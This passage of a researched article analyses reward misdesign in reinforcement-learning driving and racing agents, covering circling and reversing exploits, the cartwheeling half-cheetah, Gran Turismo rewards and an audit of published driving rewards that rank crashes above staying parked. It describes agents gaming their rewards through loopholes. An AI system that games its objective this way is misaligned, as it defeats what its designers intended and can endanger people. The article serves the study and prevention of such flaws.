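The original crash penalty had made the network hard to train, but cutting it also changed what the agents should have learned. A crash now lost no more points than one slow frame, and it ended the episode. The project ran at about 15 frames a second, so a car that took four seconds to reach 50 km/h would lose 60 points and need another four seconds at speed to regain them. A car likely to crash before then would score better by hitting the nearest wall at once.

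### Reversing and cartwheeling

Two other stories often appear alongside the circling ones, although neither machine circled. In the first, a programmer who posts as Custard Smingleigh connected a neural network to a Roomba 650, a robot vacuum cleaner. He rewarded speed and penalised contact with the bumper sensors, hoping that the robot would learn to move about without hitting things. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* quotes him as saying that it learned to drive backwards, "because there are no bumpers on the back".

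The reward must have counted reversing as speed, or reversing would not have earned any. But the main flaw was in the penalty, which measured bumper contact instead of collisions. The evidence is one social-media post without code or measurements, and Smingleigh did not describe a fix. git.nicholasjohnson.ch lists a related case from 2004, in which Peter Vamplew's line-following robot earned reward for staying on its track. It learned to reverse along a straight section by alternating left and right turns, which avoided the curve ahead.

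The other machine, the half-cheetah, is a simulated two-legged animal that moves in a vertical plane, so it can go forwards or backwards but cannot turn. Zhang, Rajan and colleagues (2021), in *On the Importance of Hyperparameter Optimization for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, trained it to move to the right as fast as possible. Their agent learned a model of how the body moves and used it to plan. The researchers tuned the settings of both the model and the planner automatically, a job people usually do by hand.

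Some of the tuned agents stopped running and cartwheeled continuously, which was much faster. In one set of experiments, the best five agents averaged around 50,000 points. In another, a tuning method that replaced agents when their performance dropped produced mostly fast runners with scores near 10,000. The other agents had discovered the cartwheel by stumbling, but this method discarded agents that stumbled.

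Krakovna's list calls the case "Half Cheetah spinning" and mentions an overflow error, meaning that a number grew too large for the computer to handle. *The importance of hyperparameter optimization for model-based reinforcement learning* (Lambert, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reports that the spinning came first. The cheetah chained cartwheels together and gained speed until it was too fast for the simulator, which issued a warning that the simulation was unstable. The paper also describes a bug that let the forward speed rise towards infinity, so faulty physics may account for some of the most extreme scores, though it isn't needed to explain why cartwheeling beat running.

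The cheetah traveled to the right very quickly, and the researchers presented this as a success for their tuning method. A designer who wanted the cheetah to run would call the same behavior reward hacking, so whether the reward was wrong depends on what the designers wanted.

### Sorting the cases

| Case | What the agent was paid for | Most likely cause | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Udacity car | Speed | Wrong reward, but unconfirmed | One second-hand line |
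| Drivebot | Forward steps without a collision | Failed learning | Detailed write-up, action counts and code |
| CoastRunners boat | Hitting targets | Wrong reward | First-hand account with a comparison of scores |
| Home robot | Avoiding collisions | Wrong reward, which rated circling and touring equally | First-hand account without measurements |
| CARLA car that repeated one action | Frames at 50 km/h or more | Failed learning | Code and training results |
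| CARLA car that circled | Unknown | Unknown | A remark in a video |
| Roomba | Speed without bumper contact | Wrong reward | One social-media post |
| Half-cheetah | Speed to the right | Wrong reward if the aim was running; a simulator bug at extreme speeds | Published experiments |

The boat and the home robot are the clearest cases of circling under a faulty reward, though neither was rewarded for speed. Like the bicycle, they could keep scoring well or avoiding a penalty by circling, without getting anywhere. A plain speed reward also allows this whenever the car has room to turn and the episode continues. A faulty reward is therefore the most plausible explanation for the Udacity car, but Kelcey's own drivebot is a reason for caution. Its reward also allowed going back and forth, yet its strange driving came mostly from the way it was trained.

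## When a speed reward leads to circling and when it leads to driving

The length of the path a car has driven is the sum of its speed at each time step multiplied by the length of the step. Apart from discounting, then, rewarding speed means rewarding path length. Each lap of a circle adds its full circumference to the path length, and nothing limits the number of laps. Displacement, the straight-line distance between the car and its starting point, returns to zero at the end of every lap. On most roads path length and displacement grow together, but in an open space a car can keep adding to its path length while staying near its starting point.

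How much a speed reward favors circling depends on how fast the car can circle and how often it would crash if it drove along the road instead.

### How fast a car can circle

At low speed, a car whose front wheels point at an angle δ to its body follows a circle of radius

R = L / tan δ

where L is the wheelbase, the distance between the front and rear axles. With a wheelbase of 2.7 metres and the wheels at 30 degrees, R is 4.7 metres. At higher speeds the limit comes from the tyres, which have to supply the sideways force that holds the car on the circle. The highest speed they allow satisfies

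v² = μgR

where g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 m/s²) and μ is the friction coefficient, the largest sideways force the tyres can supply as a fraction of the car's weight. The table takes μ as 0.8, a reasonable figure for dry tarmac.

| Radius of circle | Steering angle | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|
| 4.7 m | 30° | 6.1 m/s (22 km/h) |
| 20 m | 7.7° | 12.5 m/s (45 km/h) |
| 25 m | 6.2° | 14.0 m/s (50 km/h) |
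| 50 m | 3.1° | 19.8 m/s (71 km/h) |
| 100 m | 1.5° | 28.0 m/s (101 km/h) |

With these tyres, the CARLA tutorial's threshold of 50 km/h rules out circles with a radius below about 25 metres. But given enough open ground, a car can circle about as fast as it can drive in a straight line. On a road it may not be able to circle, because an ordinary two-lane road is about 7 metres wide and the tightest circle in the table is more than 9 metres across, or about 11 counting the width of the car.

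### The circle against the road

Let h be the chance of a crash in each second of driving, so the average time between crashes is 1/h seconds. Let ρ (rho) be the discount rate, the fraction by which a reward shrinks for each second of delay. With n steps a second, ρ is roughly n(1 − γ), so ρ is about 0.1 when γ is 0.99 and there are ten steps a second.

Suppose a crash ends the episode but carries no penalty. The chance that the car is still driving after t seconds is e^(−ht), and the reward it earns then counts for e^(−ρt) of its face value. Adding up speed v over an unlimited drive, with both factors applied, gives:

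value = v / (ρ + h)

Crashes and discounting enter the formula in the same way, because both make later seconds worth less.

The car can hold a circle with a radius of 20 metres at 12.5 m/s without ever crashing. Circling is then worth 12.5/0.1, or 125 metres of driving. Driving a road at 15 m/s is worth 15/(0.1 + h), which exceeds 125 only if h is below 0.02, so the car must average more than 50 seconds, or 750 metres, between crashes. With a γ of 0.999, ρ falls to 0.01, the circle is worth 1,250 metres, and the car must average more than 500 seconds between crashes.

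Giving more weight to future reward, through a higher γ, makes it harder for driving to earn more than circling, because a crash takes away all later reward and that reward is now worth more.

A crash penalty works in the same direction. If each crash loses C metres' worth of reward, the road is worth (v − hC)/(ρ + h). Call the speed on the road v_r and the speed on the circle v_c. Rearranging shows that the road wins when the average time between crashes is longer than:

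(v_c/ρ + C) / (v_r − v_c)

The numerator is the loss from one crash, which is the return the car could have had by circling forever plus the crash penalty. The denominator is the extra reward per second from driving along the road rather than circling.

| γ at ten steps a second | Crash penalty | Time between crashes at which the road starts to win |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | None | 50 s |
| 0.99 | 200 m | 130 s |
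| 0.999 | None | 500 s |
| 0.999 | 200 m | 580 s |

A designer who adds a crash penalty to improve safety may therefore make circling more likely, because a circling car never incurs the penalty. The threshold is similar to the indifference point, except that the alternative to driving is circling rather than not driving.

If the road is no faster than the circle, circling earns at least as much reward as driving, however safe the road is. For example, an agent that obeys a 30 km/h limit (about 8 m/s) on a street earns less than it would by driving a 20-metre circle at 12.5 m/s in a car park with no limit.

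These calculations assume a constant crash rate and no time limit. A time limit changes the figures but not the pattern. In a one-minute episode without discounting, driving along the road at 15 m/s earns more reward than the same circle only if crashes are at least about 160 seconds apart on average.

The threshold also helps to distinguish a bad reward from failed learning. Suppose a well-trained agent could average 200 seconds between crashes on this road. With a γ of 0.99 and no penalty, driving earns more than circling, so an agent that circles has failed to learn. With a γ of 0.999, the same agent would earn more by circling, and more training would not help. Even with a γ of 0.99, the agent must first go through a period of crashing every few seconds, during which circling is the better choice. A speed reward makes parking worthless, so circling replaces the parked car from earlier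 as the safe alternative to driving.

### When the crash penalty is too small

If circling is impossible or the agent never finds it, a small penalty can produce the opposite failure, reckless driving. The next table compares circling with reckless and careful driving on a road, at a γ of 0.99. The reckless car drives at 30 m/s and crashes every 20 seconds on average, while the careful car drives at 15 m/s and crashes every 1,000 seconds.

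| Crash penalty | Reckless driving | Careful driving | Circling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 m | 149 m | 125 m |
| 200 m | 133 m | 147 m | 125 m |
| 3,000 m | −800 m | 119 m | 125 m |

Careful driving scores highest only in the middle row, though it would do so with any penalty between about 160 and 2,375 metres. That range is wide, but it depends on the careful car crashing very rarely. If the careful car crashed every 100 seconds, it would beat circling only with a penalty below 125 metres, and reckless driving only with a penalty above about 260. No penalty would then make careful driving the best of the three, and a designer could spend a long time tuning the penalty without discovering this.

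Speed rewards have produced reckless driving in practice. *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes vehicles trained on a simulated three-lane highway. When speed had a large weight in the reward, the policy only accelerated, and drives soon ended in collisions. With a smaller weight, the vehicles learned to change lanes to survive longer, but they kept switching between two or three empty lanes until they received a constant reward for staying in the rightmost lane.

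*TORCS Corkscrew Challenge*, a student project, describes an agent that crashed every time at an S-bend about 2,400 metres into a 3,600-metre track in TORCS, an open-source racing simulator. The agent reached the bend at more than 180 km/h and hardly braked. By then it had collected about 2,000 points for speed, and the penalty for crashing was a flat 500 points. The project concludes that the agent earned more reward by driving fast and crashing than by driving slowly.

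That diagnosis is doubtful. A car that slowed down for the bend would have kept its points and gone on to earn more, so the totals don't show that the reward favoured the crash. To penalise late crashes more heavily, the team replaced the flat penalty with 200 points plus a tenth of the distance covered, but at 2,400 metres this comes to 440 points, which is less than before. The agent did start getting through the bend in about 35 per cent of attempts, but a heavier penalty can't be the reason. The team had also doubled the bonuses for passing distance markers beyond 2,000 metres, which seems a better explanation.

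The reward explains the next failure much better. The agent began to stop before difficult sections. An episode ended after the car had been stationary for three seconds, with a loss of 10 points, compared with 440 for a crash at the S-bend. The agent ended 62 per cent of episodes by stopping. The team then ended the episode as soon as the car fell below 20 km/h. Stopping still lost only 10 points, but the share of such endings fell to 18 per cent and the average speed rose from 45 to 82 km/h. The final reward also gave points for speed above 30 km/h, so it is hard to tell which change caused the improvement. Over the whole project, the agent completed the lap in 37 of 4,349 episodes.

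### A speed reward that worked on a real road

In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) at Wayve, a British self-driving company, trained a real car to follow a road by rewarding plain forward speed. They describe this as the first use of deep reinforcement learning on a full-sized autonomous vehicle. The car was a Renault Twizy, a two-seat electric vehicle, on a 250-metre stretch of private road. The agent received the image from one camera, along with the current speed and steering angle, and chose a new steering angle and a target speed.

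When the car strayed from its lane and could not recover, a safety driver took control, which ended the episode, and returned the car to the middle of the lane. An episode also ended if the speed went above 10 km/h. If the driver had to take over for some other reason, such as another vehicle wanting to use the road, the team could delete the episode and restore the earlier policy. Otherwise, the agent would have lost reward for events unrelated to its steering.

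| Policy | Training | Distance per intervention on the test | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | None | 7.35 m | 34 |
| Straight ahead at constant speed | None | 22.7 m | 11 |
| Learned directly from camera images | 35 episodes, 37 minutes | 143.2 m | 1 |
| Learned from compressed images | 11 episodes, 15 minutes | No interventions | 0 |

By the arithmetic above, this car should have circled if it could. At 10 km/h its tyres had more than enough grip for its tightest turn, so circling would have earned as much per second as driving along the road, without the risk that made early policies need rescuing every few metres. The car could not circle because the lane was too narrow and the safety driver ended any episode in which it left the lane for good. In an empty car park, with a driver who stepped in only to prevent collisions, the same reward formula would have rewarded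 circling.

When to end an episode also mattered in the team's simulator. The agent earned reward for the distance it travelled before leaving its lane, and Kendall and colleagues found that ending episodes conservatively led to a better policy. They describe the value of a state as the average distance the car travels before an infraction. This is only loosely true with a γ of 0.9, because at ten decisions a second, a reward one second away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. The agent was mostly learning to stay in the lane for the next second or two, which was enough on a short road at a walking to jogging pace.

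Kendall and colleagues acknowledged that their reward does not depend on a destination, and that an agent might avoid difficult manoeuvres such as turning right in Britain, which means crossing oncoming traffic. In a town, such an agent could circle the same block forever using only left turns, without breaking a rule or needing an intervention.

An agent that cannot choose its route cannot earn reward by circling. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Time Optimal Velocity Control using Prior Knowledge* (2018), the agent learns how fast a vehicle can go along a randomly generated path without rolling over or sliding off. The reward is proportional to speed while the vehicle is stable, negative when it becomes unstable, and slightly negative when it stands still. Because the path is fixed in advance, all distance driven along it counts as progress, so speed alone is a good measure of progress.

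### Speed along the track

Racing researchers have mostly chosen to reward only the part of the car's speed that points along the track. This is v cos α, where v is the car's speed and α is the angle between its heading and the direction of the track. It is negative when the car drives the wrong way, so on a straight, the gains and losses from driving in a small circle cancel.

Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015), in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning*, used this reward in TORCS, with a penalty of 1 for a collision. An episode ended if the car made no progress along the track for 500 frames, which would also have cut short any attempt at circling. Some training runs produced a policy that could complete a circuit, while others never learned to drive sensibly. Because the reward and settings were the same in every run, this difference is good evidence that the poor runs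 were failures of learning rather than of the reward. *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016) used a reward proportional to velocity along the centre of the track. Its best agent reached roughly 75 to 90 per cent of a human tester's score after about 12 hours of training.

The cancellation is not quite exact on a bend. A car that goes forwards along the outside and back along the inside gains slightly more than it loses, because the outer arc is longer. On a bend with a radius of 50 metres, a circle with a radius of 5 metres earns about 1.6 metres per lap for 31 metres of driving. Driving on round the bend earns about twenty times as much for the same distance, so the gain from circling is unlikely to matter unless going forward is very dangerous. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2018), another TORCS project, an episode ended if the car left the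 track or faced the opposite way, so the car could not complete a circle.

Projecting the speed onto the track stops circling but doesn't produce good driving by itself. Jaritz, de Charette and colleagues (2018), in *End-to-End Race Driving with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent in a realistic rally game, World Rally Championship 6. They found that v cos α could not stop the car from sliding along the guard rail. The rail runs parallel to the road, so a car scraping along it is pointing in exactly the right direction. They subtracted a term for the distance d from the middle of the road:

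reward = v(cos α − d)

In a comparison on one track, the car trained with the old reward hit objects 9.2 times per kilometre at an average of 106.3 km/h. The car trained with the new reward hit them 2.3 times per kilometre at 91.4 km/h. Neither reward penalised collisions directly. A collision reduced the reward only by slowing the car, and glancing off a guard rail apparently slowed it too little to discourage it from doing so. A run ended only if the car stopped making progress, left the road or went the wrong way.

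The discount factor may have contributed. Knox and colleagues list a time step of 33 milliseconds and a γ of 0.99 for this work, which makes ρ about 0.3. Losing the rest of the drive then reduces the agent's discounted return by only about three seconds' worth of speed.

The new term stopped the car from using the rail by rewarding it for staying near the middle of the road, but it also discouraged a good racing line, which needs the road's whole width. Jaritz and colleagues note that their car did not take bends on the inside as a racing driver would, partly because it was always trying to stay in the middle.

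### Progress and the racing agents of Gran Turismo

A more direct approach is to reward the car's progress around the track. At each step, the simulator finds the point on the centre line nearest to the car and rewards the distance that point has moved forward since the last step, counting backward movement as negative. Ignoring discounting, the small loop on a bend now earns nothing in total, because the forward and backward movements cancel. A full lap also ends where it started, but it earns the full length of the track because the point has moved all the way around.

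*Super-Human Performance in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Fuchs, Song and colleagues, 2020) used this reward in a PlayStation racing game known for realistic physics. Lap time would have been closer to the goal, but it is too sparse a reward to learn from easily. When rewarded for progress alone, the agent did not brake and ground along the walls in sharp bends, much as the rally car had done.

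Fuchs and colleagues blamed discounting. Braking gives up speed now to avoid a loss later, and with a γ of about 0.98 at ten steps a second, rewards more than a few seconds away count for little. They first tried a fixed penalty for touching a wall. Depending only on the penalty's size, the agent either ignored it or braked fully and stood still to avoid any contact. These two outcomes match the top and bottom rows of the earlier table, except that the agent stood still instead of circling.

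The wall-contact penalty that worked was proportional to the square of the car's speed, as kinetic energy is. The penalty for touching a wall at 50 m/s is then 25 times the penalty at 10 m/s, so an agent can greatly reduce it by slowing down, without having to stop. The agents learned to brake in time, starting about 100 metres before a hairpin bend. They used the full width of the track and beat the best human lap in each of three settings. In the first, the agent's time was 1:15.913, against 1:16.062 for the fastest of 52,303 players. Training took between 56 and 73 hours.

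Racing against other cars made it possible again for an agent to collect reward by going in loops. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes Gran Turismo Sophy, a Sony AI agent that raced against some of the game's best players. Its main reward was again progress along the centre line. This reward alone did not make it try to win, because it could make plenty of progress by following a fast opponent without risking a collision. The team therefore added a reward for gaining ground on nearby opponents.

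If that reward had counted only ground gained, an agent could have increased its total by repeatedly overtaking a car and dropping back, the same kind of problem as in the bicycle example. Wurman and colleagues prevented this by making the reward symmetric, so that losing ground subtracted as much as gaining it had added. They explain that this left "no positive-cycle reward loops to exploit".

Rewarding progress along a centre line can also be exploited, because a car that cuts across a corner moves a long way round the track in very little time. Sophy therefore earned no progress reward while off the course, and also received a penalty that grew with its speed. Collision penalties were harder to set. On the fastest track, raising the penalty for any collision made the agent very timid, so the team added a separate penalty for collisions that looked like Sophy's fault. Episodes lasted 150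 seconds, with ten decisions a second and a γ of 0.9896. In a July 2021 team race, four copies of Sophy lost to four leading human drivers by 86 points to 70. After more work on the training, the rewards and the opponents, Sophy won the October rematch by 104 to 52.

Later Gran Turismo projects kept the same structure. *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo* (2024) combines progress with a wall penalty, this time to stop the agent from using walls to change direction quickly. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) generated reward functions automatically and found that they fell into the same categories as Sophy's: progress, collisions, leaving the track and passing.

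### Checkpoints instead of a centre line

Rewarding progress along a centre line requires a map. *FastRLAP* (Stachowicz, Shah and colleagues, 2023) trained a real one-tenth-scale car to race round indoor and outdoor courses without a map, using the car's camera. A person first drove one slow lap, from which the system took a series of checkpoints. The main reward was the component of the car's velocity towards the next checkpoint, with penalties for collisions and getting stuck.

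This reward equals the rate at which the distance to the checkpoint shrinks, so circling on the way there earns nothing. Once the car arrives, the next checkpoint becomes the target, and the car can't collect the first one again until it has been round the course. Each lap is worth about the same amount whatever line the car takes, so the car earns more per minute by lapping faster. Under a plain speed reward, a car weaving from side to side would earn as much as one on the best line at the same speed.

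Training was not divided into episodes. If the car hit something hard or stood still for three seconds, a simple recovery program moved it and training went on. Nothing would have stopped the car from circling, but circling still gave it no advantage. This makes the setup a cleaner test of the reward than Wayve's road, where the car could not have circled for long whatever the reward.

| Course | Slow demonstration lap | Best learned lap | Human expert |
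|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor A | 54 s | 32.7 s | 25 s |
| Indoor B | 70 s | 44.2 s | 43 s |
| Indoor C | 17 s | 10.9 s | 7 s |
| Outdoor D | 43 s | 17.1 s | 18 s |
| Outdoor E | 160 s | 62.1 s | 40 s |

The car completed its first lap without a collision after 4 to 20 minutes of practice. It learned to brake late for tight corners, slide on slippery floors and keep out of tall grass, though Stachowicz and colleagues did not reward any of these directly. They limited its speed to 4.5 m/s in most experiments to avoid damage. Its typical laps late in training were slower than its best ones, at 94 seconds on Outdoor E. With the same reward but no recovery program, the car got stuck and did much worse.

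### Racing and road rewards since 2025

Researchers still use these rewards, but now give more attention to what ends an episode. *Vision based driving agent for race car simulation environments* (2025) derives a reward for centre-line progress from a display that racing drivers use, which shows the time they have gained or lost against a reference lap. If the reference lap follows the centre line at constant speed, rewarding time gained is equivalent to rewarding progress. The project also gave a bonus for finishing a lap, and separate penalties for episodes that ended because the car turned back, went backwards or made too little progress.

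*Race to Recovery* (2026) rewards progress along the centre line, penalises leaving the track, and distinguishes two ways an episode can stop. Leaving the track terminates the episode, and the agent learns to predict no further reward. Reaching 4,096 steps only truncates it, and the learning algorithm estimates the reward that would have followed. If the time limit were treated as a crash, the agent would learn to predict no further reward even when it was driving well, with nothing in its observations to explain why. The designers did not prescribe a line or driving style, and the policy learned to drift, which is the fastest way through a corner on a slippery surface.

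Racing policies have also become better at unfamiliar tracks, where Fuchs and colleagues' agent had got stuck in a hairpin. *Efficient Real-World Autonomous Racing via Attenuated Residual Policy Optimization* (2026) reports an average race time of 47.11 seconds on tracks its policy had not seen in training, compared with 46.24 seconds on its training tracks. The policy had no collisions on the new tracks.

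On ordinary roads, a small change to the formula can remove part of the protection against circling. In *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving*, the progress term, like the speed term, appears to count only while the car is travelling in the correct direction. If so, the car loses nothing for going back along the road, and driving in a small circle would earn progress, as it did for the bicycle. A separate rule prevents this by ending the episode with a penalty when the car drives off the road, but only where the road is too narrow to turn round in. A large junction might be wide enough.

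## Audits of published driving rewards, 2021 to 2024

Racing researchers could judge a reward by lap times. Researchers who train agents for ordinary roads have no such measure, and have usually judged a reward by watching how the trained agent drives. Knox and colleagues examined the rewards directly. They used each reward's formula and the rules for ending an episode to calculate the returns of a few simple drives, then checked whether ranking the drives by return gave a sensible order.

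The 19 publications they audited include every paper on reinforcement learning for driving that they found at a leading robotics or machine-learning venue, plus some from specialist driving venues. They picked ten arbitrarily for closer study and wrote to the authors for unpublished details. A first version of the audit came out in April 2021 and the final one in 2023. It consists of eight "sanity checks", which a designer can usually apply before training anything.

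| Check | What to look for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Reward for a way of driving, with no argument that it is harmless | 13 of 19 publications used shaping, and 2 more arguably did |
| Preference ordering | A worse drive that scores above a better one | 7 of 9 rewards rank a crash above staying parked |
| Risk tolerance | A crash rate that people would reject but the reward scores above not driving | Both of the other 2 rewards |
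| Learnable loophole | Bad behaviour in the trained car that raises its return | One mild case |
| Missing attribute | An outcome that matters but does not affect the reward | All 10 rewards |
| Redundant attribute | Two terms that measure the same outcome | No count given |
| Trial-and-error design | A reward tuned until the agent behaved well | All 8 teams that described their process |
| Incomplete description | No published time step, discount factor, termination rule or full formula | 9 of 10 publications |

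Knox and colleagues treat the last three as warnings and the rest as faults in the reward. In earlier versions, they also treated a missing attribute as a warning.

### Rewarding a way of driving

The shaping check is based on advice in two standard textbooks, one by Russell and Norvig and one by Sutton and Barto, to reward what you want achieved rather than how you think the agent should achieve it. A designer who doesn't follow this advice should either use a method known to be safe, such as potential-based shaping, or explain why the extra reward does no harm.

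The 13 publications rewarded behavior such as keeping to the middle of the lane, steering straight, overtaking, and staying well away from other cars. One of the two doubtful cases rewarded driving in the right-hand lane when it was free, which only some American states require by law. Eight of the 13 were among the ten that Knox and colleagues studied closely, and none of those eight separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed whether the shaping changed the best policy.

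A lane-changing reward by Huegle and colleagues (2019) fails this check for shaping. It subtracts 0.01 for every lane change, although changing lanes is sometimes the safest choice, for example to get away from an erratic driver. The check doesn't measure how much the shaping matters, so the designer still has to work that out. Here the harm is probably small. The car can earn 1 point for each two-second step, so the penalty equals the reward for a fiftieth of a second of good driving.

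Knox and colleagues argue that not every reward term distorts driving in this way. A penalty for fuel use discourages accelerating out of danger, but people do want to save fuel, so with the right weights, trading a little of it against other outcomes can make the drive better overall. Nobody wants lane-centring for its own sake, so an agent that gives up something valuable to stay nearer the middle of the lane raises its score while making the drive worse.

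Four publications used no shaping, including Wayve's, which rewarded plain forward speed. That reward passes the check for shaping, but an agent could still earn it by circling in an open car park.

### A crash halfway, or a parked car

People find it hard to score a drive consistently, but they can often say which of two drives is better. Knox and colleagues paired a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway to its destination with one in which the car never leaves its parking place. They assumed that everyone would prefer the parked car.

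They could calculate both returns for every reward except the one from Huegle and colleagues, whose task appeared to make collisions impossible. For the other nine, they left out discounting, assumed good driving up to the crash, and used a one-kilometre route for most tasks of unknown length. The table also gives the return for arriving safely.

| Task | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
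| CARLA's original driving tasks | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Roundabout in CARLA | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| City driving with turn commands | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| City driving with a motion planner | 174.8 | −3,711 | 549.6 |
| City driving at a prescribed speed | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
| Motorway driving with overtaking | 674 | 0 | 1,358 |
| Rally game | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |
| Crossing a junction | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
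| Driving through a crowd | −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 |

Only the last two rewards rank the parked car above the crash. The rally game is a special case because a video-game car doesn't have to meet the safety standards of a real road.

The reward from the 2017 paper that introduced CARLA shows how the order can go wrong. It gives the car one point for each metre of progress along the shortest route. The car loses 0.00002 points for a crash that destroys it, which is as much as it gains from a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress. It loses another 2 points if it swerves fully into the opposite lane. A car that crashes halfway along a one-kilometre route therefore keeps nearly all of its 500 points for progress.

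That same reward gives a circling car nothing. Protection against circling evidently does not bring protection against crashes.

In the reward for city driving with turn commands, the car loses 100 points for hitting a pedestrian. Driving at 60 km/h earns it that many points in a sixth of a second.

All nine rewards score a safe arrival above a crash, so an agent that can drive safely has good reason to do so, and these results don't show that the trained cars tried to crash. The wrong order matters when the agent can't drive safely, as in thick fog or with a half-trained policy, because it then scores higher by setting off than by staying put. Most of these simulated tasks didn't include the option of leaving the car at home, but anyone who reused the reward for a real car would have to consider it.

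### How many crashes are acceptable?

The two rewards that passed rank a guaranteed crash below staying parked. To measure how much crash risk they still allow, Knox and colleagues used the indifference point, the crash risk at which driving and not driving have the same average return.

Let S be the return of a successful trip, C the return of a crash halfway, and N the return of not driving. If a trip succeeds with probability p, the two options are equal when:

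p·S + (1 − p)·C = N

Solving for p gives:

p = (N − C) / (S − C)

There are then p/(1 − p) successful trips for every crash, which simplifies to (N − C)/(S − N). The numerator is what the car loses by crashing instead of staying parked, and the denominator is what it gains by arriving. A successful trip covers the full route length L, and the trip that ends in a crash covers half of it, so:

distance per crash = (p/(1 − p) + ½) × L

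The clearest worked case is a reward by Isele and colleagues (2018) for crossing a junction. The car loses 0.01 points for each step of a fifth of a second and 10 points for a collision, and gains 1 point for getting across. Knox and colleagues took the crossing to be about 20 metres long and to last four seconds, or 20 steps. Success is then worth 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. A crash after two seconds is worth −10 − 0.1 = −10.1. A car that doesn't move loses 0.01 for each of the 100 steps until time runs out, which makes −1. So:

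p = (−1 + 10.1) / (0.8 + 10.1) = 0.835

This comes to about five successful crossings per crash, or one crash every 0.11 kilometres. A car that crashed slightly less often would score higher than one that stayed still.

The agent in this task trained with a γ of 0.99. Applying this discount at every step raises the figure to about seven crossings per crash, so leaving it out makes little difference. The time limit matters more. When other objects blocked the car's view of the junction, Isele and colleagues allowed 60 seconds instead of 20, so a stationary car lost 3 points. If the crossing still took four seconds, the indifference point would fall to one crash every 47 metres. More risk would therefore be worth taking under this reward when the car could see less.

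The other reward that passed comes from LeTS-Drive (2019), a system by Cai and colleagues for driving through crowds. Its collision penalty grows with the square of the car's speed, and its indifference point is 1.02 kilometres per crash. Knox and colleagues print a crash return of −515.71 for this reward, but their formula gives about −2,342. The formula's figure also reproduces their value for p, so the printed return looks like an error that did not affect the result.

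For comparison, they used police-reported crash rates from the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Rates of Motor Vehicle Crashes, Injuries, and Deaths* (2017). They estimated the rate for a drunk teenager by multiplying the sober rate by 37, a figure from a study of blood alcohol and crash risk. The human figures below are the AAA Foundation's rates converted to kilometres.

| Reward or driver | Distance per crash |
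|---|---|
| Seven of the nine rewards | No limit: crashing on every trip beats staying parked |
| Junction reward, indifference point | 0.11 km |
| Crowd reward, indifference point | 1.02 km |
| Drunk US driver aged 16–17, rough estimate | 3,000 km |
| US driver aged 16–17 | 112,000 km |
| US driver aged 50–59 | 511,000 km |
| US driver aged 60–69 | 668,000 km |

Even the strictest reward would rate driving and parking equally for a car that crashed about 3,000 times as often as the drunk teenager. Knox and colleagues put the ratio at 2,000, and at 4,666 in their first version. The comparison is also rough because human crash rates include long stretches of quiet road, while the simulated cars only crossed junctions or pushed through crowds, where collisions are more likely per kilometre. Police reports also miss many minor bumps. These differences seem unlikely to explain a gap of several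 thousandfold.

By the same formula, the junction reward would need 5.6 million successful crossings per crash to match a sober 16-year-old, so a designer would have to raise the collision penalty from 10 points to about 10 million. A neural network would struggle to learn from a penalty that large. In the CARLA tutorial described earlier, a penalty only 200 times as large as any other reward disrupted training.

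Knox and colleagues consider starting with a small penalty and raising it to be only a training aid. They argue that the definition of good driving should not change as the agent improves.

### Loopholes, including the circle

To test for a loophole, the designer takes a drive in which the trained car misbehaved, alters it just enough to remove the bad behaviour, and compares the returns of the two drives as described earlier. If the original scores higher, the reward encourages the misbehaviour. Knox and colleagues give the example of an agent that goes round in circles to collect reward for progress and never reaches its goal.

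"Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving" reports no catastrophic loopholes in the driving literature. Its one example of a milder loophole is the rally car trained by Jaritz and colleagues, which kept to the middle of the road instead of taking the racing line. The paper suggests that designers had probably noticed the worst loopholes during testing and adjusted their rewards before publishing.

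Some published reward formulas still favour circling over arriving. The roundabout reward in Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka (2019) is highest at a speed of 5 metres per second and gives nothing for arriving. Arrival ends the episode after about 25 seconds with a return of 1,225. A car that circled at the same speed until the 50-second time limit would score about 2,400, even after the steering penalty. A termination rule prevents this by ending the episode when the car is more than two metres from its route.

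The reward Wang and colleagues (2020) used for city driving with a motion planner favours driving slowly. On an empty road, the car earns about 7.5 points per second for being far from obstacles, and 100 for arriving. Driving one kilometre at 60 km/h takes a minute and earns about 550 points. Taking 350 seconds over the same route, just inside the time limit, would earn about 2,700. The agent chooses its own target speed, so it need not lose points for driving slowly. Knox and colleagues do not report that the trained car did this, and a designer who only watched the car might never learn that the reward favoured it.

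### Missing, duplicated and undescribed

All ten rewards left out at least one outcome that Knox and colleagues considered necessary, such as obedience to the law, fuel use or the passengers' experience. They admit that this judgement is subjective. For example, the crowd reward penalises both acceleration and time, which together might account for fuel use. These penalties might also partly account for the passengers' experience, though not for their alarm when a car brakes safely but later than a person would.

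Adding terms can also lead a designer to count the same outcome twice. Penalties for collisions and for repair bills both include damage to the car, so that damage may get more weight than intended. The designer can't simply drop one of them, because the collision penalty also covers injuries to people and the repair penalty also covers ordinary wear. Knox and colleagues suggest splitting the terms so that each outcome counts once.

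The last warning sign is an incomplete description of the learning problem. Only one of the ten papers gave the reward, discount factor, termination conditions and time step in full. The motorway paper's lead author did not know how many simulated seconds a time step lasted. Knox and colleagues suspect that such gaps are correlated with faulty rewards, but did not test this.

### Tuning a reward until the car behaves

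Eight of the ten teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had used trial and error. They wrote a weighted sum of terms, trained an agent, watched it drive, and changed the weights or the terms until they were satisfied.
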